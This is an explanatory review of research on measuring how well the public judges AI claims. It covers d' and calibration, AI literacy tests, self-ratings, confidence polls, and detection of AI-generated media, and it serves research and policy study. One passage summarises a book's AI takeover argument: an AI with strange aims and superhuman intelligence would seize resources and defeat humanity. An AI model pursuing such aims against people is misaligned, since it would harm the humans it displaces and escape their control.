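# Measuring the Public's Ability to Judge AI Claims, and Its Use in Governing AI

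## What does it mean to judge an AI claim well, and why measure it?

The public's ability to judge AI claims is the tendency of ordinary citizens to accept claims that are true or well supported and reject those that are false or badly supported. This covers both what AI systems tell them and what other people tell them about AI. Psychologists, computer scientists and pollsters study this ability with tests, experiments and surveys. Their results matter for governance because citizens use AI systems, feel their effects and elect the politicians who regulate them, as Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*.

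An experiment reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first situation. In 2024, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios and said what they would do, most of them with a chatbot's help. Two participants had the same scenario, a bleed on the surface of the brain, and used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and each had to decide whether to follow that advice.

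Chatbots have since improved. In 2025 doctors reported that a 60-year-old man had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about his diet (Live Science, 2025, *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*). Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth thinks the problem now is what the answers leave out. Users may find omissions harder to judge than errors, because nothing on the screen is false.

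The second example is a public argument. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve, and do not understand the resulting systems. Training a system to act friendly therefore does not give it friendly aims, much as evolution favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, but their descendants make calorie-free sweeteners. A system with strange aims and superhuman intelligence would take the resources it wanted, and humans would lose the contest. A reply in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the intended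 aims, whether an AI with other aims would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the Harvard audience before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies go on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Nobody can tell from the poll whether this was good judgement, because the same rise would have occurred whether the audience recognised a strong argument or fell for a weak one.

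### Claims by an AI and claims about AI

A claim by an AI is anything an AI system asserts or produces for a user to accept or reject, such as an answer, a summary or an image. A claim about AI is a statement by a person or organisation about what AI can do, will do or risks doing. When testing people, the practical difference between the two is the answer key, the standard for marking a response right or wrong. Bean and colleagues could get a key from doctors. Three agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. No panel can yet supply a key for the probability of human extinction from AI. Some claims about AI do have a known answer, such as the claim that AI cannot produce new mathematics, which is false.

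Morris (2026), in *VET*, places claims about AI on three dimensions: valence (whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and change things). These dimensions distinguish four positions common in American media.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | One of Morris's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | very positive | strong | fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
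| Doom | very negative | strong | fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
| Denial | very negative | weak | slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | neutral to positive | moderate | slow | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" |

The scheme is useful for recording which kind of claim a study showed people, but less useful for judging which claims are true. Morris argues that all four narratives exaggerate something, and faults Doom for leading the public to overrate events of extremely low probability. But the probability of extinction is itself in dispute. For comparison, Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A citizen who marked down every argument that sounded like Doom would be reacting to the type of story and might never consider the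 argument itself.

### What the ability is not

The ability to judge is a pattern in what someone accepts and rejects. Surveys often measure knowledge, trust, confidence or opinion instead, but a person can have any one of these five without the others. An engineer who can explain how developers train a language model, and is wary of such models, but still pastes an invented quotation into a report has knowledge. A widower who doesn't know how his chatbot works but does whatever it suggests has trust. A student who is certain she would spot a mistake but spots none has confidence, and a voter who has wanted AI banned for years but cannot tell a good reason for it from a bad one has an opinion. None of these four people judges well. A patient who knows nothing about AI, does not much trust it, feels unsure of himself and has no view on regulation still judges well if he checks every dose the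 chatbot gives him against the leaflet in the box.

Research on news suggests that such people exist. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* (2025), students' confidence in their ability to check sources had no significant effect on how they rated true or false news. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, Democrats were better at telling the two apart but had no better insight into their own performance than Republicans did.

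### Discrimination, response bias and calibration

Researchers usually score judgement with signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of the senses, where the task might be to say whether a faint tone had sounded. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (2026) sets out the theory's four kinds of response for true and false information. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and rejecting one is a miss. Accepting a false claim is a false alarm, and rejecting one is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of true claims a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims they accept.

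Discrimination is how far acceptance differs between good claims and bad ones. The standard measure is

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52, z(30%) is about −0.52 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d' of 0 means that the person accepts bad claims exactly as readily as good ones. Response bias is a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the quality of the claim, and has its own formula:

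c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means a leaning towards accepting, a positive c a leaning towards rejecting.

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. Person A accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Person B accepts 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
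| Wrong answers rejected | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d') | 0 | about 1.05 |
| Response bias (c) | about −1.28 | 0 |

Person A cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all, yet scores four points higher than B. This is because A tends to accept answers, and most of this AI's answers are right. Somebody who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80%, higher than either of them. The ranking also depends on the AI. B is correct 70% of the time however good the AI is, while A's score falls as the AI gets worse. The two tie when 75% of the answers are right, and below that B leads. So percent correct can rank the worse judge higher, and switching to a different AI can reverse the ranking.

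With the same discrimination, B could raise the share of correct judgments to about 82% by accepting about 97% of the right answers and 79% of the wrong ones. Whether B should do so depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a person should require more evidence before objecting to a statement when a larger share of statements are true, and less when missed errors are more harmful relative to needless corrections. Accepting nearly every answer is sensible for recipes, but not for questions about a sudden headache with a stiff neck.

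A test that counts only the errors people catch gives full marks to anyone who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends mixing in surprising but true statements and penalizing people who "correct" them.

Measuring discrimination (d') separately from response bias can show whether training improved people's judgement. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts practised on 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the training might merely have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d' rose by 0.36. Their response bias shifted towards answering "AI" by 0.12, but that shift was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better discrimination.

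Unlike Person A, some people who work with an AI lean towards rejecting its advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by doctors and laypeople. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they took its advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect. These pooled rates give a d' of about 0.43, which is weak discrimination, and a c of about 0.63, which is a marked leaning towards rejecting. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so rejecting its advice this often made people's decisions less accurate.

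Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. About 80% of the statements that a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of turn out to be true. Calibration is also separate from discrimination. A person who said "80% likely to be right" about each of the hundred answers above would be perfectly calibrated but unable to pick out the bad ones. Bean and colleagues found that participants tended to feel more confident when their choice was correct, which suggests some self-insight but does not show that their confidence was at the right level. At Harvard, mean confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among newcomers. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising confidence and rising risk estimates as further evidence that people had updated their beliefs. However, a poor argument that persuaded people would produce the same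 link, and nobody can check the calibration without an answer key.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, or that its two halves agree. Short tests tend to be unreliable. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* (2026) used four true news items and two false ones, so a participant's score on false news could only be 0, 50 or 100%. One lucky guess changes that score by 50 percentage points. A perfect score also prevents d' from being calculated, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers often correct for this by adding a half to the number of hits and one to the number of items, which turns two out of two into 83%, but the correction adds no information about the person. The study reports an average d' of 0.33 and calls its figures approximate. Such an average can still be useful if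 it covers many participants, even though each person's score is nearly useless.

Validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test made up entirely of false claims might be very reliable, ranking the same people at the top every time, but measure suspicion rather than judgment. A test can also lack validity because its conditions differ from real life. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their human participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in about 61% of cases, compared with fewer than 35% for people using the same chatbots, and the two groups did poorly on different scenarios. The simulation was not a valid measure of what the public would do. The human experiment has a milder version of the same problem, because the participants did not actually have the symptoms they were asking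 about.

### Four decisions

Measurements of this kind might inform four decisions. The first is how much weight governments give to public opinion on AI. If people respond to weak arguments about AI risk just as they do to strong ones, a poll is weaker evidence of how large the risk is, although it may still be good evidence of what people want. Whether that weakens the case for public control is a separate question. Dreksler and colleagues also criticize the polls for inconsistent question design, and they found no comprehensive, long-running tracker of attitudes to AI in the United States.

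Measurement can also help decide what to teach, which is where separating discrimination from response bias is most useful. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments on 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, and their errors leaned towards disbelief by 0.32. Lessons in general distrust would push such people further towards disbelief. The experiments used news headlines, so a school system would want the same breakdown for claims made by an AI before writing a curriculum.

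Regulators also have to decide what safeguards to require of products. If users are poor at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, a notice to check the answer will not do much, and the product's design has to do more to protect them. Bean and colleagues want developers to test medical chatbots with real users before release. A lawsuit that CBS News (2026) covered in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* accuses the company of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI answer independently and that a second person decides when they disagree. In their data, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it required the second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

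The last decision is how to involve the public. A government can poll people as they are, or convene a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who study and discuss an issue before giving a judgement. In the Harvard figures, the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points after about an hour, while the ten self-described experts barely changed theirs. Newcomers make up most of any group chosen by lot, so the choice of speakers could greatly affect its judgement. An organiser would therefore want to know whether good arguments change people's minds more than bad ones do.

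## What do AI literacy tests and self-ratings tell us?

Most existing measurements that could help show how well the public judges AI claims concern AI literacy, the knowledge and skills people need to understand, use and assess AI. Researchers measure it with self-ratings, in which people report how able they think they are, or with performance tests, which have right and wrong answers. Self-ratings are much easier to make, because a statement like "I can tell when a chatbot is wrong" needs only a five-point scale, whereas a test question needs an answer key.

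That may be why self-ratings came to dominate. Lintner's 2024 review, the starting point for *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), found 16 AI literacy scales, 13 of them self-ratings and three performance tests. Nobody had tested any of the 16 across cultures. Several performance tests for adults have appeared since then, and a few researchers have given the same people both kinds of scale.

Neither AI literacy tests nor self-ratings directly measure people's ability to judge AI claims. But knowledge of AI plausibly helps people judge them, and opinion polls on the subject consist of self-ratings, so it matters how closely self-ratings track test performance.

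### How researchers build a test

The AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS) is a good example because its developers documented every step of building it. Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, started with 282 questions from earlier tests and online courses. They translated them into German where necessary, removed duplicates and badly worded questions, and wrote new ones for topics with too few. This gave them 107 multiple-choice questions. They paid 514 adults in Germany to answer all 107, which typically took about an hour, and used the answers to choose the final 51.

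The items vary a good deal in what they require. In one AICOS item, printed in *Items in the AICOS Long Version*, people use a decision tree, a branching chart that sorts things into categories, to work out where a blueberry belongs. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reprints an item from an older test for university students, in which students pick the research field that is also a subfield of AI. The correct answer is natural language processing, and the other options are blockchain, the psychology of learning and bioinformatics. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues also gave US Navy trainees a revised version of that test, which includes an item with four statements about generative AI. According to the answer key, the false one is that generative AI deeply understands the content it generates.

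A careful reader could solve the blueberry item without knowing anything about AI. The subfield item mostly tests vocabulary. The keyed answer to the item on understanding is disputable because researchers disagree about what would count as understanding, and someone who has followed that debate might hesitate longer than someone who hasn't. Bogart and colleagues dropped three other items from their analysis after deciding that the keyed answer was not clearly the only right one. Two of the three came from the older test, which its makers had already validated.

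### What an item-response model adds to a raw score

The obvious way to score a test is to count the right answers. This raw score depends on the items as much as on the person, since 40 out of 51 means one thing on an easy test and another on a hard one. Item-response models separate the two. The simplest is the Rasch model, in which the probability that a person answers an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

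where θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50% chance. A person one unit above the item's difficulty has a 73% chance, a person two units above has 88%, and a person one unit below has 27%.

The Rasch model ranks people who answered the same items exactly as their raw scores do, because under the model the number of right answers contains all the information about ability. The model is useful because it lets researchers compare people who answered different items, as long as the difficulty of the items is known. Researchers can therefore replace old items and keep the same scale. They can also see at which levels of ability the test is precise, and find items that do not fit the model, such as one that able people get wrong as often as everybody else. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to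 Assess AI Literacy*, applied the model to a 25-item test for schoolteachers in Taiwan and removed five items that did not fit. They also found that 19 of the 288 teachers were above the top of the scale, so the test was too easy to tell those teachers apart.

The Rasch model assumes that every item separates strong from weak respondents equally sharply and that nobody guesses. A fuller version drops both assumptions:

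P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here *a* is how sharply the item separates people of higher and lower ability, and *c* is the chance of getting it right without the ability, for instance by guessing. Markus and colleagues fitted the Rasch model, a version that adds only *a*, and a version that adds both *a* and *c*. The last fitted their data best. Their estimates imply that a person of average ability has a 94% chance of answering the easiest AICOS item correctly and a 28% chance on the hardest. In the model, guessing accounts for 23 of those 28 percentage points.

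A test's content depends partly on the judgement of the people who build it. In the first analysis, six items broke the usual limits on difficulty, discrimination or guessing, but Markus and colleagues kept them because they covered matters that no other item did. This was reasonable, since a test made only of items within those limits might leave out large parts of the subject.

### Internal consistency

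The usual measure of a test's reliability from a single sitting is internal consistency, the extent to which people who do well on some items also do well on the others. Researchers mostly report it as Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. The variance of a right-or-wrong item is p(1 − p), with p the share of people who answer correctly. If the items had nothing to do with one another, the variance of the total would simply equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0. When the same people keep getting items right, totals spread out further and alpha rises towards 1. AICOS has an alpha of .83, which is good by the usual standards.

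Longer tests have higher alphas, other things being equal. If a test has reliability ρ, a test k times as long made of similar items has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). This formula gives an alpha of about .53 for 12 items drawn at random from AICOS. The 12-item short version, AICOS-S, has an alpha of .71. Its items probably correlate with each other more strongly than AICOS items do on average, and the people who took it may have been more varied, which also raises alpha.

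Markus and colleagues also compared AICOS with other measures, because a high alpha does not make a test valid. AICOS scores had a correlation of .58 with 12 items from two older tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some agreement was to be expected, because both older tests had also supplied items to AICOS. The correlation with a five-question quiz based on computer science exams was .42, and people with a background in computer science did better than the rest. These results don't show whether high scorers are better at rejecting false claims. Markus and colleagues say that AICOS measures only knowledge, and that knowledge is often weakly connected with behaviour.

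### What adults score

Verí's review covers the main performance tests published since Lintner's. Four of them compare as follows.

| Test | Items | Who took it | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICOS | 51 | 514 adults in Germany | About 29 right on average |
| AICOS-S | 12 | 2,131 German-speaking adults | Median of 8 right |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues' scale | 26 | 800 internet-using adults in Israel | Some kinds of knowledge went with less trust in generative AI |
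| GLAT | 20 | 355 students in higher education | Scores predicted performance on tasks done with AI |

The 57% score on AICOS mostly reflects which items its builders chose. They wanted items of varied difficulty to spread out people's scores, and the same 514 people would have scored 80% on an easier selection. The AICOS-S norms have the same limitation. A score of 8 puts a person in the middle of the German-speaking population, but it does not show whether that person knows enough to use a medical chatbot safely or to vote on AI regulation. No test in the table has a pass mark based on what people need to know for such purposes.

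Comparisons between groups are more informative, because everyone answered the same questions. In the AICOS sample, people with a university degree averaged 31.0 correct answers and people without one averaged 26.9, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation. Men scored 1.6 points higher than women on average. Age made no difference, at least in this sample, whose average age was 33. A fifth of the participants worked in computing or data science and about half had degrees, so the sample's average of 29 is probably higher than the German public's would be.

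A fifth test, SAIL4ALL, has 52 questions by Bogart and colleagues' count, covering what AI is, what it can do, how it works and how people should use it. Respondents can answer true or false, or say how strongly they agree. According to Verí, the answers do not fit a single scale from low to high, which is a reason not to combine them into one score. For example, somebody may know a lot about how AI works but little about how people should use it.

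Klein-Avraham and colleagues make similar distinctions in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*. Their scale crosses three types of knowledge with three domains: the technology, its users and society. Content knowledge is about what AI is and where people encounter it, procedural knowledge is about how it operates, and epistemic knowledge is about how AI outputs are produced and what features they have as a result. Epistemic knowledge is the closest of the three types to judging an AI's claims, since it includes the reasons a fluent answer may be false.

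Verí reports that Israelis with more epistemic knowledge and more knowledge about society trusted generative AI less. They may be better at telling accurate AI claims from inaccurate ones, or they may only be more inclined to reject whatever an AI says, and a question about trust cannot distinguish the two. In a related study across several cultures, Klein-Avraham, Jonas and Greussing found that people who saw great benefits in generative AI and had little epistemic knowledge tended to use it for more complex and riskier questions about science. So the people who know least about AI's limitations may encounter them most often, though a survey like this cannot show that the lack of knowledge is the cause.

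GLAT, the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test, has the best evidence of a link to performance. In the GLAT study, 83 people took the test, rated their own ChatGPT skills and completed tasks using generative AI. GLAT scores predicted performance on the tasks, but the self-ratings did not once the analysis controlled for GLAT score, earlier performance and skill in reading charts. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT items require knowledge of terms such as tokenization, the splitting of text into the units a model processes. Teachers who don't know the word are likely to get such an item wrong, even if they use AI sensibly in class.

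Bogart and colleagues raised the same objection. They trained Navy personnel in robotics and in using AI, then had them compete at practical tasks. Scores did not improve with training on either the older student test or their own revision of it, and neither test predicted performance in general. A set of multiple-choice questions about work situations did better. In one of these, engineers have written only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue" in their reports on landing gear, and the trainee has to recognize that an AI model will struggle to learn from such inconsistent labels. Scores on these questions correlated closely with scores on some of the practical tasks, but the second round had only 13 trainees and a comparison group of five, so this could be luck. The idea is still plausible, because working out what has gone wrong is closer to judging than recalling a term is.

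### Too coarse for a person, good enough for a population

Test builders like short tests because, as *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* explains, AI literacy is often one of many things a questionnaire measures, and fewer items may mean that more people take part. Whether 12 items are enough depends on whether the test is meant to measure a person or a population, and the published AICOS-S figures allow a rough calculation.

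With a mean score near 8, the item variances add up to at most 12 × ⅔ × ⅓, or about 2.67. The formula above, with an alpha of .71, then gives a total-score variance of at most about 7.6, so the standard deviation of the scores is at most about 2.8 points.

The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between the score a person gets and the average they would get over many equivalent tests:

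standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 2.8 × √0.29 ≈ 1.5 points

For somebody who scores 8 on AICOS-S, the 95% range for their true score is about 5 to 11. The test's norms set the cut-offs for low and high scorers at 4 and 11, near the 15th and 85th percentiles, so this range covers almost everything between "low" and "high". Two people's scores would have to differ by about four points before one could be fairly sure which of them knows more. An employer who used AICOS-S to decide who needs training would often get it wrong. Raising the reliability to .90, a common requirement for decisions about individuals, would take about 44 items of the same quality.

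The standard error of a population mean is much smaller, because the errors of many people largely cancel out:

standard deviation / √(number of people) = 2.8 / √2,131 ≈ 0.06 points

The national average therefore has a margin of sampling error of about 0.12 points either way. Even between two groups of 200 people, a difference of about 0.55 points is enough to stand out from chance. A pollster could put these 12 items in a survey and learn with fair precision whether older people know less than younger ones, or whether a country's average has risen in two years. This assumes that the sample resembles the population and that people answer for themselves, though in online panels some answers may come from a chatbot.

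### Do people know how much they know?

Self-ratings would be a cheap substitute for tests if people who rated themselves highly also scored highly. Researchers have compared the Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS) with test scores more often than any other self-rating scale. In its short version (Koch, Carolus and colleagues, *MAILS*, 2024), people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on ten statements, including one about being able to assess the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI.

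Verí pooled the three studies that report a correlation between total scores on both kinds of measure.

| Test | People | Correlation with MAILS |
|---|---|---|
| Older test for university students | 120 | .21 |
| AICOS | 514 | .04 |
| AICOS-S | 2,131 | .05 |

The pooled correlation between self-ratings and test scores is .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156. If both measures follow the bell curve, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one with the higher self-rating also has the higher test score about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At the upper end of the interval, the figure is 55%.

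All three studies come from one research programme and use versions of the same self-rating scale, so the result might not hold for other scales. The largest study, which has 77% of the weight, also reports a p-value that doesn't match its correlation and sample size. The reported value is .11, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give about .02. A value of .11 would fit a sample of about 1,000, so perhaps only half the participants completed both measures, but the article doesn't explain the discrepancy. Without that study, the pooled correlation is .107, with an interval from −.747 to .828, which rules out very little. The two larger studies agree with each other, and nothing in the data suggests a strong relationship, but the pooled correlation is weak evidence about people in general.

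Zhang and colleagues gave the performance test to 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan, and also asked them to rate themselves on statements such as being able to distinguish AI devices from other devices. This comparison is fairer than the German ones in one important respect, because both measures were based on the same framework of concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. MAILS includes statements about managing one's emotions and resisting persuasion, which AICOS does not test, so one would not expect their scores to match perfectly.

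Teachers' self-ratings still matched their test scores poorly, with 12 correlations between parts of the two ranging from .07 to .24. The highest was between self-rated and tested understanding of concepts. Self-rated ability to evaluate AI, the part closest to judging claims, had a correlation of only .10 with tested ability to evaluate what AI can do. Teachers' ratings of their own ethical awareness correlated more strongly with their knowledge of concepts (.23) than with their answers on practical and ethical use (.11). The ratings seem to reflect general comfort with AI more than particular skills.

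### Why noise does not explain the gap

Unreliable measurements make correlations look smaller than they are. If a bathroom scale and a tape measure both gave partly random readings, height and weight would seem less related than they really are. One can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For AICOS, with a reliability of .83, and the short MAILS, with .77, the result is

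.04 / √(.83 × .77) = .04 / .80 ≈ .05

With perfectly reliable measures, the correlation would still be about .05. Even the most favourable Taiwanese correlation would rise only from .24 to about .32. For measurement error to shrink a true correlation of .50 to .04, both measures would need a reliability of about .08, and no published scale has a reliability close to that low.

A more likely explanation is that people use rating scales differently. Two people with the same ability may rate themselves 7 and 5, and each would give the same answer again next week. This consistency makes self-ratings look reliable, although the difference has nothing to do with ability. People also compare themselves with those around them. A programmer who works with machine-learning engineers may feel ignorant, while someone who has tried a chatbot may feel like an expert if none of their friends have. And someone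 who does not know what there is to know about AI has little to base a rating on.

A correlation near zero means that self-ratings don't sort people by ability. It doesn't show that people in general overrate themselves, because it can occur whether the average rating is too high, too low or just right. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of teachers with similar patterns of answers and found six. One group of 43 teachers had high self-ratings and lower test scores, and another of 59 had low self-ratings and near-average scores. In the other four groups, the two measures roughly agreed. But "high" and "low" are relative to the other teachers in the sample, so the analysis could not have shown whether teachers as a body overestimate or underestimate themselves. To test that, people would have to predict their results in the same units as the test, such as how many of the 12 items they expect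 to get right.

Some self-reports do better. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire developed over six studies with 1,341 people. It covers whether people verify what an AI tells them, want to understand how the models work, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. In the last study, which included a fact-checking task with a chatbot, people with higher scores used more ways of checking and judged more accurately whether claims were true. People may have a better idea of what they usually do than of how good they are at it. A pollster with room for only a few questions would probably learn more by asking how respondents check an AI's answers than by asking how confident they are.

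### Surveys of confidence

Polls mostly ask people how confident they are, and the results seem to contradict one another. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that 56% of American adults were not confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 American users, in which 95.4% were at least "somewhat confident" that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

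Part of the difference comes from who answered. KFF included people who never use AI, while Warren and colleagues took only people who used it at least once a month. Among the AI users in the KFF poll, 49% were confident, compared with 32% of non-users. Most of the rest comes from the answer options. KFF offered two confident answers and two unconfident ones. Warren and colleagues offered five:

| Answer | Share of users |
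|---|---|
| Extremely confident | 13.8% |
| Quite confident | 30.9% |
| Moderately confident | 34.5% |
| Somewhat confident | 16.2% |
| Not at all confident | 4.6% |

Four of the five options express some confidence, so almost everyone counts as confident. Counting only "quite" and "extremely" gives 44.7%, close to KFF's 49% of users. Respondents in the two polls may have been about equally confident.

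*Public’s confidence in its ability to evaluate AI-generated text cause for concern* (Boston University, 2024) reports a similar result from a third survey, conducted with Ipsos. Americans rated how far they agreed that they could do certain tasks in evaluating AI-generated text, and the average was 3.26 out of 5. Numbering the five answers in Warren and colleagues' survey from 1 to 5 gives an average of 3.33. The answer labels differ, so the match could be partly accidental, but the headlines "95% are confident" and "cause for concern" describe very similar averages.

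Yi Grace Ji, who led the Boston University survey, thought the average was worrying, especially since people tend to overestimate their abilities. A higher average would not necessarily have been reassuring, because without a performance test there is no way to tell greater ability from greater overestimation.

Confidence in spotting AI-made content varies even more between polls. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* (2025) found that 57% of US adults felt able to do this, while Search Engine Journal reports a Pew Research Center figure of 12%.

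Questions about experience have a different weakness, which is that people can only report the errors they noticed. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of users said that a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the past 30 days, but this doesn't show how vigilant they were. The 19% who said "never" may have asked easy questions, or may have believed everything the chatbot told them.

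### Outdated items and tests with AI switched on

Performance tests avoid these difficulties but have two of their own, and progress in AI makes both worse. The first is that answer keys go out of date. The older student test included an item on how to find out whether a conversation partner is a human or an AI. The answer marked correct was to make ironic remarks, which humans understood better. Bogart and colleagues removed the item because AI systems have since become good at irony, so a person with outdated knowledge would now score better on it than someone who follows the field. In all, they dropped 17 of the 30 items they had used from that test as esoteric, outdated or off topic.

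Markus and colleagues expect the same to happen to AICOS and recommend regular revisions. Items can also become too easy while their answers remain correct. One AICOS item, about what a "prompt" is, was already easy for the people who took the test. As more people learn the word, average scores will rise even if nobody has become better at dealing with AI. If researchers replace such items, raw scores from different years are no longer comparable. An item-response model helps by using unchanged items to link the old version to the new one, but only as long as enough of those items stay valid and keep the same difficulty.

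The other difficulty is whether to let people use an AI assistant during the test. The AICOS participants promised not to use any aids, and a script recorded when they left the browser tab, but it could not detect a chatbot used on a phone. Such help is cheating if researchers want to measure what people know unaided. But most people can ask an AI whenever they like outside the test, so a test without one may be a poor measure of how they would manage there. Schools had the same argument about calculators. The US national assessment of school achievement now classifies its mathematics items by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary.

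*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies the fuller item-response formula above to tests taken with an AI assistant. In that formula, c was the chance of getting an item right without the ability. Here it becomes the chance that a person passes by pasting the question into the assistant and submitting its answer, which the paper calls the item's AI floor. If the AI always gets an item right, the floor is 1, everyone passes, and the item doesn't measure the person's ability. Compared with a floor of zero, a floor of one half means an item gives only a third as much information about people whose ability matches its difficulty, so a test needs three times as many items to be equally precise. A current chatbot would presumably answer most of a multiple-choice knowledge test correctly, which makes such tests nearly useless when AI is allowed.

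Making the test questions harder does not easily solve this problem. The paper reports about 700 simulations, run in October 2026, in which a current model did workplace tasks with little or no human contribution. The model detected conflicting figures in the materials in 10 out of 10 runs, and it corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source. The paper therefore suggests a two-part test in which a person does a piece of work with an AI, then answers questions about that work without it. It cites an earlier finding that about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted themselves. The paper's own evidence so far comes from simulated candidates, and the researchers are developing a commercial test of this kind, so they have an interest in the result.

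Whether a test should let people use AI may depend on the kind of claim. A voter who reads in the newspaper that AI will soon design new viruses can ask a chatbot about it, so a test that forbids this would underrate how well the voter can judge the claim in practice. When the doubtful claim comes from the chatbot itself, what the person can notice unaided matters more. The paper also cites Riedl and Weidmann, who measured people's ability alone and with an AI and found that the ability to work with an AI was a distinct trait. If that also holds for judging claims, a government would need two scores for its citizens, and existing literacy tests provide at most one.

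## Can people tell AI-made text, images, sound and video from the real thing?

Besides measuring what people know about AI, researchers test whether they can recognise what it produces. In the standard experiment, participants see a mix of real items, such as photographs, and AI-generated ones, usually half and half. The items appear one at a time, and participants must label each "real" or "AI". Someone who guesses is right 50% of the time on average, which is called the chance level.

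In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, using quotas to match each country's population. Each participant judged whether about 30 faces, news articles or speech recordings were real or AI-generated. Accuracy on faces was below 50% in all three countries (48.6% in the United States, 45.9% in Germany and 49.9% in China). On text it ranged from 51.5% to 54.5%. On speech it was 51% in the United States, 52% in China and 59% in Germany, where the synthetic voices sounded more robotic.

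The Americans who saw faces had a strong response bias towards accepting them, rating 74% of the real faces and 78% of the generated ones as human. Their score was near 50%, as it would be with random guessing, but people guessing at random would have rated only about half of each group as human.

### Results from before 2025

Frank and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2022, using faces from StyleGAN2, articles from GPT-3 and speech from Tacotron 2. Far better systems have since replaced all three, so the results are out of date. Most of the research in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) is out of date for the same reason. This meta-analysis searched for studies up to October 2024 and covered 56 papers with 86,155 participants.

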